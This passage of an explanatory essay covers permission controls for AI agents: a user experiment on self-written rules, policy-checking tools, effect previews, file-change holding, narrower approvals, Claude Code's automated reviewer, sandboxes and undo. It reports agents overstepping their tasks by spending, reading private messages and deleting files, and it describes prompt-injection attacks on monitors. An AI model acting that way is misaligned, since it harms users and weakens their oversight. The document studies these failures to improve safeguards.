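After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). On average, they let through about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions. The adjusted gap with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required work in every group, so people who approved each action did not block more overreach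 by refusing everything.

The time saving was small and uncertain. People with rules spent about 98 seconds answering requests, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the four rules. Yan's adjusted estimate is an overall saving of 13 seconds, but the data are consistent with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan expects the savings to grow because people write the rules once and then use them every day, but an 11-minute study could not test that.

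Participants rated how much in control they felt, how hard the process was, how unsure they were, how well they understood each decision and whether they would use the interface for a real assistant. None of these ratings differed reliably between the people with rules and either of the other groups. The people who let through the most overreach felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a company could not have detected the weaker protection by asking users whether they felt in control.

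Before collecting the data, Yan had also registered predictions that self-written rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences more closely, but the results supported neither prediction.

### Where the overreach got through

Each of the 35 people with rules faced seven cases of overreach, or 245 in total. Their rules handled them as follows:

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Ran | Blocked |
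|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **245** | **148** | **97** |

In 133 cases, or 90% of the overreach that ran, a person saw a description of the action and approved it. Allow rules let through only the other 15, though a careless allow rule is the obvious danger in a standing policy. Of the 35 participants, 33 approved overreach at least once.

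The published counts make it possible to estimate how the group would have done if it had answered requests as the per-action group did. Yan does not report this calculation. It applies the per-action group's approval rate for each action to the 199 requests, which gives about 81 approvals in place of the actual 133:

```text
blocked = 245 − 15 run by allow rules − 81 approved
        = 149, or about 61%
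```

The per-action group blocked 59.6%, so the whole shortfall came from the requests that remained after people had written their rules. The few rules that settled a case did no harm on balance. They decided 46 cases and let 15 through, while about 18 would have got through at the per-action group's rates.

The higher approval rate was not confined to one kind of action:

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
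|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These percentages cover only people who received a request, and the last column leaves out those who had chosen "Never" or "Do it automatically". People strongly opposed to an action may therefore be missing from that column, but their absence cannot explain the pattern. Even if everyone who received no request would have refused, the approval rate would still be higher among people with rules for all seven actions, though only barely for the airport call. For the lounge pass, it would be 19 of 35 (54%),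 compared with 11 of 34 (32%) in the per-action group.

The airport call also shows that people sometimes welcome overreach. Yan counts the call as overreach because the task did not include it, but nearly everyone in every group was happy for the assistant to make it. Excluding it makes the contrast slightly larger, with people with rules approving 61% of the remaining requests and the per-action group approving 32%.

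### Stating a preference and committing to a decision

Of the 140 rules, 114 were ask rules, 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 people chose to be asked in all four categories. Their policies decided nothing in advance in those categories, so their protection depended entirely on their later answers.

Yan explains this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who would rather an assistant didn't read their messages can hold that preference and still weigh each new request, which an ask rule lets them do. Choosing "Never" commits them to refusing every request before they know its details.

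*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) describes strategies people use to reduce the burden of deciding case by case, such as adopting a rule or delegating. Some of these strategies take a lot of effort beforehand and little when the decision arrives. A firm permission rule is one example, because its author has to think about future cases in advance. An ask rule takes almost no thought to write, but someone then has to decide each case.

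The questions from before the simulated day show how often people stopped short of committing. With 35 people and four categories, there were 140 pairs of answers:

| Answers to the two examples in a category | Pairs | Became an ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask me first" both times | 52 | 51 |
| Two different answers | 66 | 53 |
| "Never" both times, or "Do it automatically" both times | 22 | 10 |

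The first two rows are easy to understand, since people who wanted to be asked both times chose to be asked, and people whose answers differed could not express both in a single rule. The third row is more surprising because people who had given the same firm answer twice set a matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases. Two examples are too few to establish a lasting preference, but people were reluctant to commit to a rule even when their answers agreed.

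Some of them later acted against their first answer. In 56 cases, a person had said "Never" to an example of the same action before the day began, but had an ask rule when the assistant attempted it. They approved 24 of these requests. The approvals broke no rule, and some people may have had a good reason to change their minds, such as finding that the travel insurance cost only $12. But anyone who used the earlier "Never" to predict what the assistant would be able to do would have been wrong in more than 40% of these cases.

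Other studies suggest that many people want to be asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the final decision to them. One participant wanted an agent to coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Participants in the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues also often left the next decision open.

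People can also be unhappy when an agent doesn't ask. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students use a real agent for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted to approve an email to a professor, at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some regretted delegating a task even when they rated the result a success, because the agent hadn't shown them what it was about to do. Yan's participants chose an ask rule for sending and publishing in 31 of 35 cases. But when the assistant asked to announce publicly that they were travelling, almost half of those asked said yes, even though the announcement could also tell a burglar that their home was empty.

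A defender of ask rules could reply that some decisions depend on the situation. Mazurek, Klemperer and colleagues (2011) had people spend a week using a simulated system that asked them about access to their files at home as requests arose. The researchers found that people's wishes changed with circumstances in ways that traditional rules can't easily express, and concluded that asking at the time is a useful way to set policy, despite clear disadvantages. For such decisions, an ask rule may be the most accurate rule a person can write.

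That is a good argument for asking, but it doesn't show that approving a policy amounts to overseeing the actions under it. When a person chose an ask rule, any oversight came from their later answer, which is a per-action approval with all the weaknesses of one.

### The category where "Never" cost nothing

In three of the four categories, people had a good reason to avoid firm rules. Spending, for example, covered both the airport ride they needed and the lounge pass they had not requested, so "Never" would have blocked both and "Do it automatically" would have allowed both. Outside private information, people wrote only six "Never" rules, which blocked 11 cases of overreach and 11 required actions.

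Private information was different because the assistant didn't need any of it for the task. It tried to read bank transactions and private messages, and "Never" would have stopped both without blocking any useful work, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Two chose "Do it automatically", and the 23 who chose "Ask me first" approved 32 of the 46 requests they received to read private information. If all 23 had chosen "Never" and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked about 53% of overreach instead of 39.6%.

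So the mixture of useful and unwanted actions in a category cannot be the only reason people chose to be asked. But they didn't know the assistant would have no legitimate need for private information that day. A real assistant might have to open someone's messages to find a hotel address, and a person who expected that could sensibly choose an ask rule over "Never". The two earlier questions about private information described access the person had not requested, while a "Never" rule would also have blocked access they did request. Some people who said "Never" to both examples and then chose an ask rule may have noticed this difference.

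In hindsight, "Never" was clearly the better choice. But someone writing a policy is uncertain about future cases, and that uncertainty is one of the main reasons for wanting to be asked.

### Why people with rules approved more

In the experiment, people with rules approved more overreach, but the study wasn't designed to find out why. Yan did not ask people for their reasons, and the analysis of approvals was exploratory. Several explanations are possible, and nobody has tested any of them in this setting.

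Writing rules might make people feel safer and therefore take more risks. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied a similar effect in privacy, which they call the control paradox. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary (2012), people with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences. In Yan's experiment, however, the people with rules did not report feeling more in control than the others. Either the effect was too small for a single question to detect, or something else was responsible.

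People may also have trusted their rules to filter out the worst actions and assumed that whatever reached them was probably acceptable. That assumption would have been wrong, because an ask rule doesn't filter anything out. Or choosing "Ask me first" when "Never" was available may have made approval feel like the expected answer, since they had already declined to forbid that kind of action. The per-action group didn't make this choice.

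The instructions could also have affected how often people refused. Yan told people with the automated reviewer that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so they could take each request as a sign of doubt. Neither the people with rules nor the per-action group had this hint, yet the per-action group refused the most.

Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference. People with rules answered fewer requests than the per-action group and took slightly longer over each one, about nine seconds instead of eight. The rarity of overreach doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up about 52% of the requests that people with rules received and 39% of those in the per-action group, and people usually miss fewer dangerous items when they are more common.

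### How much weight the result can bear

The recruitment is a weakness because Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Any difference between early and late recruits could distort the comparison. As a check, Yan repeated the analysis with only the first 100 submissions, 94 of which remained after exclusions. The gap with the per-action group was 25.0 points, larger than in the full sample, so the later recruits did not create it. But only 16 people in that analysis had written rules, and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

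The participants also had nothing to lose, because the bank account, the messages and the $25 were imaginary. People might guard their own more carefully. The stakes were imaginary for all three groups, so this affects the approval rates more than the gap between them. It could still have affected the gap if people with something to lose would have written stricter rules.

A policy with four broad categories is also crude. People might have written fewer ask rules if they could have allowed spending on transport and forbidden optional extras. The three groups differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how many requests they saw, so the result applies to this whole design and does not show that writing one's own rules is itself harmful.

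The experiment tested all the designs under easier conditions than real use, because Yan assigned each action to its category by hand and the automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach. A working product would need software to decide whether a tool spends money or deletes something, and its mistakes could let through actions that a person had chosen never to allow. Yan built such a program around a language model and simulated "Never" rules on 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending the uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

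### What the result implies for developers and administrators

Yan studied people who do not work in software. Developers might respond differently because they can often foresee what a command will do and can write much narrower rules. An example in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lets the agent fetch pages from one named website and denies the usual command-line download tools. Rules this specific give a developer less reason to leave the decision open.

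Developers also seem to make the opposite mistake, since many of them have allow rules that permit almost anything. A developer who allows `python *` just to stop a series of prompts has not made up their mind about the programs the agent will write next week, but the software will let those programs run. The premise then fails because the rule settles cases that its author never considered.

Public files suggest that such rules are less common, but they probably give an incomplete picture. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 coding-agent setups on GitHub and found broad permission to run code in 67 (2.5%). The share was 12.6% among the 533 setups with files for hooks or settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends that developers keep their saved approvals in a personal file outside the shared project, so a scan of shared files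 would miss most of the rules that developers create by clicking "don't ask again".

Many developers also write instructions for Claude Code in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which the model reads but the harness does not enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and estimated that only 4% to 16% of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strict the comparison was. For example, no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets", because Claude Code's permission rules test commands and file paths, not what a file contains. A developer who writes that sentence may well believe the rule will be followed, but the outcome still depends on how the model interprets it. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own scanners or hooks, which the study did not examine.

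Some of these written rules have the same problem as the four categories. One allows the agent to run `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, only when the team is making a release. A deny rule would block those releases too. An ask rule would request approval each time, and a developer in the middle of a release would expect to say yes.

Cloud administrators cannot postpone a decision as Yan's participants did, because IAM has no ask rules. An administrator who is unsure must either allow or deny the action, and usually has more reason to allow too much than too little. Suppose the storage company's administrator doesn't know whether the agent will ever need to delete payment logs. If she allows deletion in IAM and relies on an ask rule in the harness to protect the logs, whoever answers the agent's request that day will make the decision.

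## Ways to show consequences and to limit them

Some tools could help the storage company's administrator with that decision by showing her what a policy permits or what an action would change. Others could limit the damage if she allowed too much. Each addresses only some of the ways policy approval fails.

### Checking every request at once

AWS's testing tools tell an administrator whether a policy allows a particular request, but she has to think of the request first. Zelkova, another AWS tool, can check all possible requests together. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it translates a policy into a logical formula and passes the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make it true. For the storage agent, the company could ask the solver to do this:

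```text
find a request such that
  the policy allows it, and
  it deletes a file outside logs-*
```

Any solution is an example of a request the company should worry about, such as deleting `contracts/acme.pdf`. If the solver proves there is no solution, the policy allows no such deletion, including any that nobody has thought of. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains that Zelkova can establish results this broad because it uses proofs instead of pattern matching. But the proof covers only the policies in the formula, so it would not reveal that the agent can read contracts by switching to the reporting role, because that permission is in a different policy.

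A solver can also compare two policies by their effects. It searches for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, then for the reverse. If neither exists, the policies permit the same requests, even if they are written differently.

Someone still has to choose which question to ask about a policy. AWS says that Zelkova derives the questions itself, so customers no longer have to. This works for questions that matter to almost everyone, such as whether a policy opens data to the public. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS wanted a definition of "public" that needs no extra information from the customer. The definition identifies the accounts, networks and users that a policy names, and treats any access beyond a small trusted set as public.

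The storage rule would easily pass that check because it gives access to a single role inside the company. It would also pass a quick look at IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that summarizes a policy in short statements of who has access, according to *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*. Neither would flag that the agent can delete last week's payment log, because AWS can't determine that the company wants to keep it.

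### Counting what a policy allows

An administrator who cannot think of a specific bad request might still want to know how much a policy allows. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a counting problem. Its tool, Quacky, translates a policy into logic, as Zelkova does, and then counts the solutions instead of looking for one. Quacky can also measure how much more one policy permits than another.

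A sudden jump in the count is a useful warning. If an agent proposes a "small fix" to its policy that makes the permitted set a billion times larger, someone should look at the fix. But the count gives equal weight to every possible file name. If names can use any of 95 characters, narrowing `logs-web/*` to `logs-web/2024-*` fixes five more characters and cuts the number of possible names by a factor of nearly eight billion, although it might protect only a few hundred real files. Adding one signed contract to the policy would raise the count by only one, however important the contract is.

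### From a policy to a readable summary

The 41 readers in the experiment understood policies much better with a computed summary. The summaries came from PolicySummarizer (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*), which is designed so that a language model can improve the wording but its output does not ultimately determine what the policy is taken to mean. It works in four steps, which the musician's policy can illustrate.

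1. The program translates the policy into logic and builds an automaton from it. An automaton reads a request one character at a time, moves between a fixed set of states as it goes, and ends in an accepting state only if the policy allows the request.
2. It keeps the part of the automaton that concerns resources and converts it into a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. This pattern is exact but hard to read. For the musician's policy, it has more than 4,000 characters.
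3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites the pattern in a shorter form. For the musician, the short version covers names that start with `mp3s/A1/` and end with `.mp3`, and names that start with `lyrics/A1/` and end with `.txt`.
4. The program counts the names that each pattern matches, up to a maximum length, and compares them:

```text
similarity = names that both patterns match
           ÷ names that at least one pattern matches
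```

If the similarity reaches a threshold set by the user, the program shows the short pattern. Otherwise it shows the long, exact one.

Counting matches can reveal some mistakes that a reader could easily miss. If the model left out the full stop before `mp3`, its pattern would match about 95 times as many names, and the similarity would fall to about 1%. Other mistakes barely change the score. If the model left out the lyrics files, the similarity would still be about 99.99%, because the fixed part of a lyrics name is two characters longer, which makes possible lyrics names about 9,000 times rarer than song names below the maximum length. A musician with a threshold of 99% would then read a summary that omits every public lyrics file. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 100% for important reviews, which this summary would not meet.

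The short pattern matched the exact one perfectly for 497 of 546 AWS policies (91%) and had almost nothing in common with it for 27. Scores for built-in Microsoft and Google roles were higher, at 98 and 94 out of 100. Each result is the best of five attempts by the model. With a threshold of 1, a reader would get the long pattern for about one AWS policy in eleven, and those may be the policies that most need explaining.

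For AWS, the check also covers only names of up to 100 characters. The summary describes resources but not operations, so for the storage agent it would list names that start with `logs-` but not show that the agent can delete those resources. The researchers say the same method could cover operations and conditions too.

They also explain why they did not have a model write the policy, in an argument they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If an administrator can state completely and unambiguously what the policy should permit, ordinary software can turn that statement into a policy without a language model. If the statement is incomplete, there is nothing definite to check the model's policy against.

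This is a good reason not to trust a drafted policy just because it fits the request. But an incomplete statement can still support a partial check. The storage company may be unable to list every file its agent should delete but be certain that it must never delete a contract, and a solver can test a drafted policy against that requirement. People can also recognise a mistake they did not think to forbid. An administrator who reads that a policy covers `logs-payments` may realise only then that she wants to keep those files.

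### Approving the effect instead of the command

A policy summary shows which requests the policy permits but not what those requests would do. Most approval prompts don't show this either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays are plans and line-by-line previews of file changes, but that most prompts in commercial products show only a command.

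A command's effect can also change between approval and execution. Suppose the storage agent asks to delete every file that a search returns. The person sees 365 old logs and agrees, but a colleague moves some contracts into the same area before the deletion starts. The agent then runs the approved command and deletes the contracts too. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Its remedy, EffectGuard, does a trial run of a risky action to find out what it would change. The person approves those changes, and just before the action runs, EffectGuard checks that it still wouldn't make any others.

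In tests with 1,377 actions proposed by real agents, the usual kinds of approval let an unsafe, broader effect through in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless actions. The tests used four controlled settings. EffectGuard also needs tools that can predict their effects in a trial run, and many cannot. *LEANGUARD* (2026) protects approvals in a similar way, by making each confirmation work only once, for one exact proposal and one version of the data. The agent cannot get an action approved by claiming that a customer has already agreed.

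Another option is to let the action run but hold its results. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the changes an operation made with the approved outcome before saving them permanently. On 12 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault. But the researchers had written down the correct outcome of each task beforehand, which a developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test usually can't do.

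### Trying out a rule before approving it

These checks concern single actions. To preview a standing policy, a company could replay its agent's past actions and see which ones the new rule would have allowed. For the storage agent, a replay would turn `logs-*` into a list of real files, which would make an unwanted deletion easy to spot. But a replay includes only requests the agent has already made. If the agent has never tried to delete a recent payment log, none would appear in the list, and `logs-*` would look safe. A solver, by contrast, can find a request that nobody has made.

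Yan suggests showing people representative actions before they choose a rule, along with an estimate of how often the rule would ask them to decide again. This could correct the impression that an ask rule is a cautious choice. Nobody has tested the suggestion, and a few examples may not be enough, because people in Yan's experiment judged two examples in each category before writing their rules, and most still chose to be asked.

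The choice of examples probably matters a great deal. Three old website logs would make `logs-*` look harmless, while last week's payment log would show how far the rule extends. PolicySummarizer gives indirect evidence that typical examples are a poor guide to a rule. When Vatsa and colleagues gave the model a sample of permitted names instead of the exact pattern, the average similarity for AWS policies fell from 91% to 72%. A person might generalise from a sample more sensibly than a 2025 model did, but would lack the same information.

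### Holding file changes for review

Coding agents change many files, and a person can judge those changes more easily than the commands that made them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent works as if its changes had been applied, but it cannot accept them itself. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes.

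In the YoloFS example, an agent builds a program that depends on malicious code. The build command looks ordinary, so a normal prompt would give the user little reason to refuse. YoloFS lets the command start without a prompt. When the hidden code tries to read the user's private login key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that file. It has to ask first because reading a secret can't be undone. After the command, the agent also sees a list of the changes the command made and can return to an earlier state.

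In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job and left it for the user to find in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed fewer decisions from the user.

YoloFS covers only files on the user's own computer, so it could not take back an email or restore a cloud database. The final review is also a single approval of many changes, and a tired user could accept a long list as carelessly as a series of prompts. Still, a list of deleted files is much easier to check than the scripts that deleted them.

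### Reading more into a rejected plan

Showing people a plan also gives them something better to judge than single commands. Anthropic's figures seem to support this. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single-action prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Some of the gap would appear even if people were no more careful with plans. A plan contains many actions, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If a person objected to 3% of steps, and the steps were independent, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps:

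```text
1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39
```

Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the agent has not started work and can write another. Many rejections may accept most of the plan but ask for a change, such as doing the tests first. And people choose when to ask for a plan, and probably do so for harder jobs, where there is more to disagree about. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans people accepted. An experiment like the one with 1,053 testers, with a harmful step planted in each plan, would answer the question much better.

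A person who approves a plan, even after reading it carefully, has approved only a description of the work, and the agent may need to depart from it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving permission in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to explore, then looks for a plan that works within the permissions it has, and separately requests any more it needs. This would help with excess permission, since the agent would gather information about the job before anyone had to decide what permissions it needs. The review lists this as a direction for research, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people make better decisions.

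### Approvals that stop at a boundary

Clicking "Always allow" can turn one harmless action into permission for everything a tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that makes the same click cover much less. When an agent wants to search a file for prices, the user can allow searches in that file or in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

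ConLeash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the result goes, whether the data is sensitive and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier approval then covers a new action under these conditions:

```text
covered if the new action
  takes data from the same place or a narrower one,
  sends it to the same place or a narrower one,
  involves no more sensitive data, and
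  does nothing the approval did not include
```

ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one action to the next. Suppose a user has forbidden the agent to send files from outside the project to external recipients. If the agent compresses such a file and tries to email the archive, ConLeash blocks the email, even if the user has approved both tools. Separate rules for each tool would miss this dangerous combination.

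The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. In 291 of 1,435 actions, the agent went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and "Always allow" stopped none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in a different project. Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

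The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the actions using ConLeash's definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous or that the user did not authorise, and many of the 291 may have been neither. If ConLeash asked about all 278, it would interrupt the average session between five and six times, sometimes for work the user wanted.

In a study of 16 people, participants chose "Always allow" for 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. The results show that people will use narrower permissions if the screen offers them, which is encouraging because 13 of the 16 said they normally click "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. The results do not show that people chose the right boundary, since someone in a hurry could pick the broadest option on the list.

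ConLeash also depends on a language model to describe each action before the fixed rules apply, and a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. Its rules cannot express limits such as "allow for today", so they probably could not express the storage company's age limit either. ConLeash would ask for approval again if the agent moved from `logs-web` to `logs-payments`, but it would not detect that a lawyer needed one of the website logs.

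### Fixed rules with an automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic, built-in and user rules settle many actions first, edits to files inside the project run without review, and the reviewer judges most of the rest.

This order would leave the reviewer little to check if a user had already allowed `python *`. Auto mode therefore sets aside rules that allow any shell command, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package managers that can run scripts. A narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter, stays in force. Anthropic admits its list of dangerous rules is bound to be incomplete, so a user could still have a rule that looks narrow but lets the agent run any program.

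The reviewer first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower one that decides whether the flag was justified. In Anthropic's tests, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. People face the same trade-off between interruptions and missed overreach when they write rules.

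When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending company secrets to an outside service. The reviewer should refuse these even if the user asks for them, so it doesn't have to judge whether the user agreed. But a model still has to recognise that an action falls in a forbidden category, so a hard deny is less certain to work than a deny rule that blocks an exact command.

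More information about an action's setting can also improve the reviewer. It now checks whether a code repository is public before an upload, so it could distinguish Monday's harmless `git push` from Wednesday's leak. Anthropic added this kind of information after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with artificial examples. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed then fell from 12% to 7%.

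In another test of attacks hidden in web pages and files, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for only a little of this result, because an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models with no permission checks.

Willison objects to relying on a check that sometimes fails. He imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download files before running the tests. The download command looks like a normal part of the work, but it runs a program that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

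Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a reviewer misses 17% of overreach and an agent overreaches ten times, at least one action has about an 84% chance of getting through, assuming the misses are independent. A patient attacker would not need independent misses, because the attacker could reuse whatever worked. Willison prefers to run agents without access to the data or tools that could cause serious harm, which would make the reviewer's mistakes matter less.

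### Isolation and undo

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever command it runs, so there is no need to predict which commands will be harmful. Whoever sets it up must still predict which files and networks the work will need, which is as hard as writing a least-privilege policy.

Users often switch off sandboxes that are too strict. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox unsuited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers like this push users to disable the protection. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes several agents that did more than people had asked without leaving the permitted workspace.

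With undo, the company can repair an agent's mistake later, as long as a good copy exists and someone notices in time. Suppose the storage company moves deleted logs to an area that the agent cannot reach and keeps them for 90 days. If the lawyers look for their payment log within that time, they can get it back, even though no one told the agent about the lawsuit. The company would pay for an extra 90 days of storage.

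Many users could not undo the damage an agent had done. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Developers often rely on Git to restore old versions of code, but it doesn't save files they have set it to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's records. Most users in the reports noticed the harm immediately, but in about one case in ten they noticed only later, when the last good copy could already be gone.

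Yan also suggests that an interface could start a reversible action after a short countdown, so the user could cancel it but wouldn't have to approve it. This would reduce prompts, but unlike a backup, a countdown protects users only while they are watching the screen.

Isolation and undo complement each other. Undo can restore a deleted file but cannot make a leaked password secret again, so a company should rely on isolation for secrets. Undo can help with files that an agent has to change, which isolation cannot protect. Both limit the damage from a badly written rule, so an administrator can reasonably spend less time on each rule.

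### What 21 proposals leave out

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed ways for users to control agents. They looked at whether each one takes little effort from the user, expresses its rules in a precise formal language, and enforces them deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same answer without a model's judgement.

Every proposal had at least one of three qualities, which were low user effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. Twelve were designed for low effort, and of those, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest. AC4A, the system that flags redundant calendar permissions, lets people describe rules in plain language but does not define them formally, and it relies on outside developers' checks, which may themselves use AI. PRUDENTIA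 has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but it takes a lot of effort because it prompts the user to make exceptions on every request.

The three qualities are hard to combine because the easiest way to write a rule is to say roughly what you want, and a model then has to turn that into something precise. The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox arises for the same reason. ConLeash lets people choose a rule with one click and applies it with a deterministic solver, but a model still labels the action. Michael and Roesner think a system with all three qualities is achievable. Such a system would apply people's rules exactly, even when a rule turns out to be wrong.

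That makes it important to be able to change a rule later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow this. The five commercial agents Michael and Roesner examined generally do better, with exceptions. A session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, keeps access to any folder the user has given it, even if the user returns to the session much later. As far as they could tell, the only ways to permanently revoke that access were to change the computer's own settings, where possible, or to uninstall the app.
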